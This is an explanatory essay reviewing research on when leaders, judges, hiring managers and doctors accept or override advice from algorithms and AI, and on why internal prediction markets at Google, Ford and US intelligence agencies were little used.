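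Board Agenda's *Why insecure leaders trust algorithms over advisers* (2019) quotes Kieran Moynihan, who advises company boards. He thinks an insecure chief executive may find a machine's guidance more appealing than a director's challenge because the machine doesn't make him face his weaknesses. He also worries that such an executive will isolate himself. AI could therefore help an insecure leader take advice while also making it easier for him to stop talking to people.

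This advantage might not carry over to governments, for at least two reasons. One is that an AI's warning often reaches a leader through a person. If a deputy minister brings a president an AI forecast that the president's budget will fail, the president may feel that the deputy is correcting him, and the deputy, unlike the AI, might be a rival for the president's job.

The students also worked in private cubicles, and nobody publicly compared their estimates with the algorithm's. In Seljeseth's argument, following advice can mean both giving way to a rival and looking incompetent. An algorithm removes the first problem, but a leader can still look incompetent beside it. An opposition party could publish an AI's inflation forecasts next to the finance minister's every month to embarrass her. Kahneman described executives whose pay depends on the belief that they have unusually good judgement.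 For them, such a comparison could be worse than losing an argument to a colleague.

We should therefore be careful about inferring why a leader uses AI privately but opposes publishing its forecasts. She may fear being outdone in public, but Hanson's argument about avoiding accountability would explain her behavior equally well. Overconfidence is a less likely explanation, because a leader who merely overrates her own forecasts should discount the AI in private too. She would also have no particular reason to oppose publication, since she would expect her forecasts to beat the AI's.

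### From students to heads of state

Writing about a time when you had power is very different from governing a country. Tost et al. and See et al. checked that their writing exercises had worked by asking people how powerful they had felt in the event they wrote about. The answers confirm that people remembered the right sort of event, but not that they felt powerful while they were estimating the value of coins in a jar. Seljeseth's leadership roles were more realistic, but they lasted less than an afternoon and gave the leader control over one imaginary subordinate.

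The effect might be much larger in presidents. They hold real power for years, often among people who have reasons to flatter them. They may also have won office partly because they were confident, in which case they would be overconfident even if power had no effect on them. But See and colleagues' Study 1, which looked at people with real power at work, found only a slight link between power and taking advice. Its participants were 28 on average and probably few of them were very powerful, so the study can't show whether the effect is larger in presidents.

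There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect among presidents. They know their advisers and can learn which of them are usually right, whereas the participants got advice from strangers. A president's mistakes also have far greater consequences than mistakes in an experiment, and See and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which powerful people paid more attention to information that helped them reach their goals. See and colleagues also note that their results might not hold for yes-or-no decisions, which include many of the most important ones a president makes.

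Many heads of state probably overrate their own judgement and will give good AI advice too little weight. These studies offer much weaker support for the claim that they will reject the advice because it comes from a machine. The one experiment here that compared a machine with a person found no sign of bias against the machine among secure leaders, and insecure leaders favoured it.

Even if the average effects hold for heads of state, they would be a poor guide to any particular one. In Seljeseth's first experiment, insecurity lowered the average weight leaders placed on advice by 0.10, but the standard deviation within each group was between 0.21 and 0.26, so many insecure leaders took more advice than many secure ones. A company with a thousand managers could plan around the average, but a president's record of changing his mind is probably better evidence than his power of whether he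 will listen to an AI.

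## What do professionals do when a better algorithm advises them?

Judges, doctors and hiring managers are more like heads of state than students guessing the value of coins are. They make consequential decisions for a living, their standing depends on their judgement, and they can usually ignore a computer's advice when they disagree with it. Some have worked with algorithmic advice for two decades, and researchers have checked how their decisions turned out. Two laboratory findings that at first seem contradictory help explain what these professionals do.

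### Before and after the algorithm makes a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical model. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how each one had ranked among classmates. The model did the same task with the same data.

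One group first saw how accurate the model's predictions were for 15 applicants. Another group made 15 predictions and saw how accurate their own were, a third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants would determine their bonus.

The model's predictions were off by about 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by about 27, so betting on the model paid better. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

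The same thing happened in a task where the model outperformed people by much more. Participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results reduced trust even among people who expected it to make more perfect predictions than they would. Of those who had seen the results, 55% still bet on the model, compared with 63% of those who had not.

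Part of the trouble was that people expected far too much. Those with no experience of the airline task thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it managed 6. They expected to rank 17 perfectly themselves and managed about 2. Seeing the model's errors made people less confident in it, but seeing their own errors generally didn't make them less confident in themselves.

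*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. People also relied more on the algorithm when predicting how popular songs would be and who would find whom attractive. Researchers who study decision-making had predicted the opposite.

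The two papers are consistent because Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task with 403 new people who had not seen any results, and 88% bet on the model over another participant, while 66% bet on it over themselves.

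People tend to start out fairly willing to trust an algorithm, especially when the alternative is a stranger, and become less willing as they watch it make mistakes. People also differ a lot. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people in a range of settings split about equally between a human decision-maker and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it, but many others did not.

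A leader with a regular AI adviser will soon be in the position of someone who has seen the results. A monthly oil price forecast is nearly always wrong by at least a few cents, so a finance minister will have seen dozens of errors by the end of her term. She will have made larger errors herself, but Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that she will hold those against herself less. (People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers, as *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found.)

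People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. Logg and colleagues told another group of participants that their advice came either from one person picked at random from 314 or from an algorithm that had averaged all 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, when the weights should have been about 0.5 and close to 1. By the formula for implied precision, a weight of 0.34 means that people treated the average of 314 estimates as about half as precise as their own guess.

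This reluctance to give up a first guess persists even when two AI systems advise one person. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* describes an online game in which 69 participants forecast the outcomes of a city's municipal tasks. After seeing both systems' recommendations, they still gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight.

### Experts who discount everybody

In their last experiment, the closest to a government setting, Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 people from an online panel. Both groups guessed a man's weight and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The researchers then gave them advice from participants in a forecasting tournament and attributed it either to the forecasters or to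 an algorithm.

The online participants, who were amateurs, gave the algorithm's advice more weight than advice from human forecasters, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people. When it came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the amateurs' because the professionals made less use of the advice.

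Three forecasts are too few to judge anyone's accuracy well, and one piece of advice was poor: it put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 at 12%, and the United States imposed some on 29 December. There is therefore stronger evidence that the professionals ignored advice than that ignoring it made them less accurate. They also discounted advice from human forecasters, so the result doesn't show a particular dislike of machines. This matches See and colleagues' finding that people who felt powerful were too sure of their own estimates.

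How much people rely on an algorithm's advice seems to depend heavily on their confidence in their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people logic questions and an AI adviser, and found that those who overestimated their own scores relied on the AI less. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. But people who had previously underrated themselves then used the AI's advice less well, perhaps because they had learned that they were better than they thought. Publishing a comparison of ministers' forecasts with an AI's could have the same effect on ministers who had underrated themselves.

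### Judges

In American courts, a bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. The decision depends heavily on predictions, such as whether the defendant will return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to make that prediction using several hundred thousand New York City cases. In their simulations, following the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to about 42% without increasing failures to appear. The judges had released about half of the defendants the algorithm rated the riskiest 1%.

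Such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by relying on differences in leniency among judges who see similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm pick the riskiest to jail, until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judges', using defendants whose behaviour they knew.

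The study shows that the algorithm could have helped these judges, but not whether they would have followed its advice, because they never saw its predictions. Evidence on that question comes from Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score and made release without a money bond the default for most defendants. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, examined more than a million cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have received immediate release without a money bond, but judges granted it to about 29% at the first bail decision.

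The law changed how judges set bail, but it only slightly increased the number of people released, and that increase shrank as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose, so the Kentucky judges were not obviously wrong to override the recommendations so often. They may have been stubborn, or they may have cared more about crime than the legislators who chose the default did.

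In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, so banning overrides would prevent their improvements as well as the other judges' mistakes.

Sentencing judges in Virginia did take some notice of a score that predicts a defendant's risk of reoffending. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences than before and those with low scores got shorter ones. But the paper found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

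The courts' experience suggests two ways that AI advice to leaders could fail. In Kentucky, the official recommendation was the legal default, but it lost much of its influence because judges could depart from it. In Virginia, the advice changed decisions without clearly improving the outcome it was supposed to improve. Counting how often ministers changed course after reading AI advice would therefore not show whether the advice had improved results.

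### Hiring managers

Managers who hire for call centres and similar jobs make the same kind of decision hundreds of times, and their employer can see how long each new worker stays. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whomever they liked.

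After the firms adopted the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. Some managers often hired yellow applicants when green ones were available, and others rarely did. Managers who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

This is about the closest available evidence on what happens when a chief executive overrules an algorithm about staff, and the overrides made results worse on average. But the firms were hiring for routine jobs, and a test that predicts who will stay in a telephone job for six months may be much less useful for predicting who would make a good foreign minister.

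### Doctors

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Confident predictions made them more accurate, while uncertain ones made them less accurate.

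The radiologists gave probabilities, so overrides can't simply be counted, but the researchers could compare how much the radiologists changed their estimates after seeing the AI's prediction with how much they should have. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated it as if it were independent of their reading, when both were based on the same image. A minister could make the second mistake by treating an AI's forecast as confirmation of her staff's when both relied on the same ministry figures.

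A 2024 trial found a more striking version of the same result with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer systems have long since overtaken, as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the doctors without GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

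The trial cannot show how much of the gap came from doctors refusing good advice, though many people took that to be the explanation. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt. The doctors had no training in using it and chose what to ask, so some may have asked narrow questions and never received the advice that GPT-4 gave the researchers.

Later trials suggest that better use of AI closes much of the gap. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on how to manage a patient's care, which requires weighing risks and preferences more than diagnosis does. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

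*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested a different way for doctors and AI to work together. The doctor and the AI each diagnosed the case separately, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who used this system scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for doctors with ordinary resources and 90% for the AI alone. The trial had only 70 clinicians, and the difference between the AI and the doctors who used it could have been chance.

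The AI had a clearer lead over the doctors using it in a trial in Pakistan by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026). The doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. Those with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored about 71%, compared with 43% for those without it. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. However, those doctors outscored it in 31% of cases, so always deferring to it would have lowered their scores on those.

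Doctors in these trials improved a good deal when they got the AI's whole answer, or some practice in asking for it, so the trials do not support the claim that experts simply will not listen to AI. In none of the diagnosis trials did doctors with AI do better on average than the AI alone. But this does not show that doctors add nothing, since all of these trials used written cases, in which the patient's story had already been turned into a tidy summary.

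### Private information, different goals and plain error

A professional might override a good algorithm because she knows something it doesn't, because she cares about something other than the outcome it predicts, or because she is mistaken. The decision looks the same in each case. A bail judge who jails a man with a low risk score may have heard him threaten a witness, may care more about the victim's fears than about the chance of a missed court date, or may have misread his face.

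Dietvorst and colleagues' studies rule out two of these possibilities by design. Participants had the same data as the model, so they had no private information, and their bonus depended on accuracy. Choosing their own predictions was therefore a mistake, unless making them was worth more to them than the money they lost. Real professionals may have private information or other goals, so it is harder to tell whether they are making a mistake when they reject an algorithm's advice.

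If professionals override an algorithm because they have private information, their decisions should turn out better than its recommendations. This was true of the best tenth of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, who seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The other judges appeared to overreact to striking details. Private information also helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, who were more accurate when given the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

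Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether New York judges' private information helped them. They trained a second algorithm to predict what a judge would decide using only the facts in the file. A judge's real decision differs from this prediction because of everything the file leaves out, such as the defendant's manner in court, the lawyers' arguments and the judge's mood. If those things were useful on the whole, the real decisions should have been better than the predicted ones. They were worse, so on average the judges would have been better off without the extra information.

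Hoffman and colleagues made a similar comparison in hiring. Managers sometimes passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, and the same firm later hired some of those green applicants. They stayed longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them, so the managers' extra knowledge had led to worse choices.

Different goals are harder to test for, because an override that fails by the algorithm's standard may still achieve what the professional wanted. In Virginia, judges were often lenient towards young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count this leniency as a prediction error. But judges have long considered young people less blameworthy, and a judge who does can agree with the risk score and still give a shorter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have overstated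 judges' errors for this reason.

One way to check whether professionals were pursuing other goals is to measure outcomes they might plausibly want. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce both violent crime and other offences while jailing a smaller share of black and Hispanic defendants. This makes it harder to argue that the judges sacrificed accuracy for fairness or public safety. But some judges may still have wanted to avoid blame for releasing somebody who went on to kill, and others may have followed the score only when it suited what they already thought.

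If overrides do badly by every reasonable standard and the person's extra information doesn't help, the remaining explanation is plain error. Error seems to explain much of the disagreement in New York bail decisions and call centre hiring. In Virginia, different goals explain an important part of it. In radiology, experts had useful private information but also made errors in combining it with the AI's.

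The same tests would rarely work on a president, who makes too few comparable decisions. She also has far more private information than a bail judge, and voters chose her partly for her goals. Outsiders usually won't be able to tell which explanation is correct for a single decision, such as whether to abandon a trade deal. They could tell more easily when a minister overrides routine forecasts, because the only goal is accuracy and the results come in every month.

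Some professionals never override an algorithm because they don't use it in the first place. In *It is there, and you need it*, Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024) interviewed five software developers and five scientists at a research centre where few people used the AI tools they needed. The scientists who demonstrated the software struggled to operate it by typing commands, which the developers had assumed scientists could do, and one described installing it as "absolute hell". Ten interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but low use of an AI tool in a ministry might also have more to do with bad instructions than with pride.

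### Following advice that makes things worse

People can also abandon a good judgement because an algorithm disagrees with it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, looked at an earlier experiment in which people estimated the chance that a defendant would violate the terms of release. In 36% of the predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. After seeing the algorithm's estimate, people made theirs less accurate in 32% of those cases, or about one in nine of all predictions. They may have had no evidence that the algorithm was wrong, so this isn't necessarily automation bias.

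Noti and Chen then ran their own experiment with 1,096 people recruited online, none of them chosen for legal expertise. They scored each prediction as 1 minus its squared error, so higher scores are better.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | People's score | Algorithm's score on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.805 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| When a trained system judged that it would help | 0.781 | 0.801 |
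| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.803 |

People who always saw the algorithm's estimate did better than those who never saw it, but worse than the algorithm. The last row shows people who did not see the estimate when it would not have helped, which the researchers determined from what each defendant had actually done. This group beat the algorithm. Human judgment could therefore add something, but people who saw every estimate could not tell well enough which ones to ignore.

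No real adviser knows the outcomes beforehand, so 0.825 is an upper limit. The trained system in the third row is more realistic, and it raised people's performance only part of the way to that limit. It gave advice on 37% of the predictions, so professionals might do better with an AI that doesn't always give advice.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Withholding some advice might also make people more willing to accept the rest. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can only improve a decision if it contradicts the expert's first judgement. Working through each contradiction takes time, and a judge with a crowded court or a president with a full diary may stop bothering.

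In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people respond differently to an AI's advice if it sometimes gives none. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. About half got advice from the AI every time. The others got none on two of the first six decisions. The AI had told them it would advise only when its input was likely to help, but the researchers had picked the two decisions at random. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

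Among the roughly 30% who rated their financial skills highest, 38.2% accepted the advice if the AI had always advised them and 53.3% if it had sometimes stayed silent. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% with occasional silence, a drop that could easily be chance. How people responded to the silences depended on how skilled they thought they were, and their actual accuracy made no detectable difference.

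The adviser's silences seem to have kept acceptance from falling more than they raised it. When self-rated experts got constant advice, their acceptance of corrections to wrong answers fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the experiment, although that fall on its own might be chance. The advice was always sound, and nobody learned whether their answers were right, so these experts weren't reacting to mistakes as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had. Experts may lose patience with a good adviser simply because the advice is constant.

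The researchers think the effort of evaluating advice tires people. Self-rated experts reported less mental strain when the AI was sometimes silent, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about 2 points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, leaving most of the effect unexplained. The participants were also online volunteers who rated their own financial skills highly, so the results may not apply to someone like a central bank governor.

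Some evidence from real professionals suggests that an AI can be useful without commenting on everything. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool developed by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. It ran in the background during consultations and interrupted clinicians only when it detected a possible mistake. Over nearly 40,000 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study didn't compare the tool with a version that interrupted every time, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from interrupting selectively.

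## Why would an institution refuse advice that would help it, and can it afford to?

Bail judges and hiring managers who override a good algorithm may be protecting themselves rather than misjudging the case, because a bad decision has different consequences for them than for the institutions they work for. Even an official who is modest, well calibrated and comfortable with algorithms can therefore have a good reason to ignore advice that would help her employer.

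### Who takes the blame

As an illustration, suppose an official who approves or rejects licence applications gets 30% of them wrong on her own, but would get only 20% wrong if she always followed the agency's AI. Over 1,000 applications, following the AI would reduce her mistakes from 300 to 200, so the agency would like her to follow it.

But she also cares about the penalty she faces for each mistake. Let the penalty be 1 for an ordinary mistake, which might mean an awkward meeting, and k for a mistake made on the AI's advice. Her expected penalty per application is 0.30 if she works alone and 0.20 × k if she follows the AI. These are equal when k = 1.5. Suppose k is 2 because her superiors think "the computer told me to" is a worse excuse than an honest misjudgement. Her expected penalty from following the AI is then 0.40 per application, so she is safer ignoring it, and the agency gets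 100 extra mistakes as a result.

The threshold is her error rate divided by the AI's, so it rises as the AI improves. If the AI erred 10% of the time, k would have to exceed 3 for her to do better by ignoring it, and at 5% it would have to exceed 6. This helps to distinguish blame from ego as a reason for resisting AI. The ego claim implies that people will resist AI more as it improves, while the blame example implies that they will resist it less, unless their superiors also become angrier about an AI's mistakes as those become rarer.

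Institutions can also make the opposite error and accept advice they should reject. Suppose an official receives a penalty of 1 point for a mistake made in line with the AI and 4 points for a mistake made after overriding it, because an auditor will ask why she ignored the system. She spots what looks like a forged signature and is 70% sure that the AI is wrong to recommend approval. Her expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points if she approves the application and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points if she rejects it, so she approves it even though she thinks she should reject it. She would reject it only if she were more than 80% sure that the AI was wrong. Although her decision looks like automation bias to an outsider, training her to notice the AI's errors would not help, because she already suspected this one.

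A president answers to voters, who could punish her more or less for a mistake made on an AI's advice than for one of her own. Her opponents might ridicule her for letting a computer start a recession. But Shulman expects politicians to cite trusted AI to deflect blame. If citing the AI halved the blame for a mistake, a president who errs 30% of the time could expect less blame by following any AI that errs less than 60% of the time, even one that errs more often than she does.

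*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes working conditions that could produce either kind of error. Managers usually choose the software, while the staff who use it remain responsible for the decisions. They must also decide faster than before and check the recommendations of a system they may only partly understand. The paper cites research on courts and online newsrooms in which managers praised new algorithms and employees avoided them as much as they could. It also cites research in which people with little say accepted an algorithm's decisions without question. We can't tell from either finding how large the penalties were, and an agency would have to find out what its own staff expect to happen to them.

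### Who loses from a good forecast

A forecast can cause trouble for people before anyone makes a decision. The best evidence comes from prediction markets inside companies and governments, which gave managers accurate and sometimes unwelcome forecasts long before AI could. If a contract that pays $1 when a project finishes on time trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of finishing on time at about 60%.

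Advice most obviously hurts the people whose projects it makes look bad. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, cite a 1990s experiment at Siemens in which an internal prediction market forecast that the company would definitely miss a software project's deadline, even when its planning tools suggested that it could meet it. A project leader who had promised that date to the board would not want the forecast posted on the company's intranet.

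People close to a project also tend to forecast in its favour. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) matched bets at Google to data on who worked on what. Members of a project's team and their friends were more likely than other traders to bet on a good outcome. They may have been sincere. New recruits were especially optimistic, and contracts on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 points higher when Google's share price had risen by 2%, which looks more like mood than strategy. A larger group of experienced engineers bet the other way and corrected much of the bias, but an executive who asks only the team for an estimate doesn't get that correction.

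A recorded forecast also makes it harder for officials to excuse their mistakes. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 American national security professionals about why intelligence agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasts. One suspected that mid-level bureaucrats would be very apprehensive about such tools because they would create a record of where the bureaucrats had been inaccurate. This was speculation about other people's motives, but better evidence is hard to get because few officials would admit to having this motive.

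A better forecast can also shift influence between departments. Google has to predict how much computing it will need so that it can buy computers, power and land for its data centres. A forecast that is too high can waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and one that is too low can leave the company's core products short of capacity. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes offering to improve these forecasts with an internal market he ran. Most managers accepted that the market would make the forecasts more accurate. However, the existing process also involved judgements about which parts of the business should get scarce capacity, and the market might have disrupted those judgements. The managers also had little to gain from accuracy, because their incentives were to make the forecasts easy to explain, adjust and combine with other systems.

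Regional offices in a health ministry could resist an AI that forecasts hospital admissions, even if it would save lives. If they win their budgets by arguing for their own forecasts, a more accurate forecast from the capital reduces their bargaining power.

### Prediction markets at Google and Ford

Google opened its first internal prediction market, Prophit, to all employees in April 2005. Over the next three years, about a fifth of them bet on it, for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter and a place on the leaderboard. The markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives, such as how many people would use Gmail.

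The executives acted on the market's forecast at least once. They had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior manager for a new project, and market prices implied very little chance of success in the seventh. One of them told a company-wide meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". They then changed the plans for the team and the kind of candidate they wanted, and made the hire that quarter.

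Ford's market is the clearest test of accuracy because Ford already paid experts to forecast its weekly sales and took their forecasts very seriously. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the market's forecasts with the experts' for six vehicle models over 13 weeks. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower, so its typical error, measured in sales, was about 13% smaller. Chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.104). Google had no formal forecasts, but experts such as product managers had divided the possible outcomes into ranges they considered equally likely. The market was more accurate than the forecasts implied by those ranges, though the experts may not have put much effort into them.

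A second market at Ford was meant to predict which new car features would appeal to focus groups, but it badly overrated those that employees felt lukewarm about. Cowgill had also helped create Google's market before he became an economist, so he wasn't a disinterested judge of it. Still, the markets seem to have been at least as good as the forecasts managers already had.

Google closed Prophit in 2011 anyway. According to Schwarz, the company had always meant to launch it to the public, but American gambling law was an obstacle. Google lobbied the federal regulator of futures markets for permission, but the 2008 financial crisis had made Washington wary of new financial products. The team then struggled to get engineers, and its core members left. Cowgill later regretted that the team had treated the internal market as a stepping stone rather than a product in its own right. Nothing in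 this account suggests that executives closed the market because they disliked its forecasts.

Schwarz met something closer to deliberate refusal at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. He built a small market to forecast how engineering projects would affect safety, and showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice-president said the market would help spread safety information between divisions, but that this ran counter to his own division's goal of restricting it.

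Back at Google in 2020, Schwarz started a second market, and about 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022. It missed its best chance to be useful. Six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and surprised Google's top executives, Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language model teams held a contest to forecast when Google would add language models to its own products, but executives would have wanted to know when Microsoft would add them. Schwarz now thinks forecasts about competitors are the easier place to start, because they involve almost no internal politics.

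Many other large companies have tried prediction markets, including Boeing, Goldman Sachs and Microsoft, but most used them only briefly. At Hewlett-Packard, the market seems to have stopped when a collaboration with academics ended. Koch Industries, a large American materials company, is an exception. A senior manager in strategic planning picked 58 employees to forecast commodity prices and economic statistics. All but one took part, and the market was still running five years later. Koch's market mostly forecast events outside the company, which fits Schwarz's advice.

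### The American intelligence market

American intelligence agencies ran a bigger experiment. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, where people traded in points instead of money. According to Samotin and colleagues, about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which researchers later found to be more accurate than predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. (At least one researcher thought it was too soon to tell, partly because ordinary reports also draw on several people's judgement.)

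The agencies also paid outside teams to compete at combining forecasts from polls of the public. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the classified market by 25–30%.

Hardly anyone used the results. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that analysts cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports in all the time it ran. None of the 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to put the poll forecasts into a finished report.

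Funding for the market ran out in 2020. The immediate reason was that the research agency which had helped launch it decided running a mature system was not its job. The National Intelligence Council had taken over the market for a while but handed it back, and no other office took responsibility for it.

Samotin and colleagues grouped the interviewees' answers by obstacle, and one answer could count under several. Fifteen people cited bureaucratic politics, 14 cited a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 12 cited ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned distrust of unfamiliar methods.

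It is easy to read too much into these figures. "Bureaucratic politics" covers both analysts' fear of being second-guessed and the absence of any office whose job was to promote the market. The answers also come from a question about how to make new forecasting programmes last, which is not quite the same as asking why the old ones failed.

Some of the interviewees' comments suggest snobbery more than fear. One former analyst had thought the market was for bored people without an actual job. Mark Lowenthal, once a senior CIA and State Department analyst, was equally dismissive of crowd forecasts in the Los Angeles Times (2012): "Crowds produce riots. Experts produce wisdom." A crowd forecast gives no extra weight to seniority, and an agency's senior experts decide whether to cite it.

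Another interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, but some do. Suppose evacuating an embassy would do 30 units of harm and being caught in a coup would do 100. A minister should then evacuate if the chance of a coup is above 30%, so she should keep staff there at 20% and evacuate them at 40%. The complaint is fairer when nobody has worked out which decisions the forecast would change. Several interviewees found the forecasts interesting but irrelevant to any choice they faced.

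Other government forecasting programmes have lasted. Ciocca and colleagues cite Cosmic Bazaar, a British crowd forecasting platform, as a success. A CIA project that uses statistics to forecast political instability began in 1994 and was still running in 2022. Governments can therefore keep a forecasting system going, although forecasts of instability in foreign countries embarrass few people at home.

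### Hanson's explanation and duller ones

Besides leaders' wish to avoid accountability, Hanson points to their need to impress. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), he says he thinks people work for and support leaders who impress them, and that tracking a leader's own forecasts could make her less impressive. A leader might then oppose the tracking even if none of her projects was in trouble.

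*Fail Faster* also offers a reason why so few people propose a market. Proposing one on a colleague's project implies that people will not tell the truth about it through the usual channels, which is insulting unless markets are already standard. A company might remain without markets because nobody wants to be the first to propose one.

In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Hanson starts from the observation that companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts and almost nothing on checking their accuracy. This would be strange if they mainly wanted accuracy. But checking old forecasts is also tedious and doesn't earn anyone a promotion, so the observation doesn't prove that anybody is avoiding the results.

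Yagudin and colleagues, who wrote their report for a lending company considering a prediction market, say they are much surer that corporate markets fail to catch on than of why. They take Hanson's explanation seriously but add several more ordinary ones. The software was clumsy, and few employees had practice thinking about probabilities. It is hard to write a question with a clear answer that employees know something about and that would change a decision. Even a 20% improvement in decisions might be too small for anyone to notice, so a company could abandon a market that was working.

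One mundane obstacle is that decision-makers do not always know how to act on forecasts. Hanson himself makes this point in notes published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which add that many organisations already have a department that sends forecasts out. Forecasts of what would happen under each option would be more useful, though AI is still weaker at those.

Another argument against Hanson is that companies readily buy software that forecasts sales, staff turnover and even project deadlines, which a manager afraid of exposure should dislike as much as a prediction market. But a manager might want to know that her project will be late without wanting everyone else to know, and the manager who buys the software can usually decide who sees the results. By contrast, Google put its prediction market's prices on the home page of the company intranet.

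The markets closed mostly because of gambling law, staff departures and a research agency's mandate. Hanson's explanation seems more useful for understanding why so few senior people fought to save markets that worked, though poor questions and ignorance of the markets' record probably also contributed.

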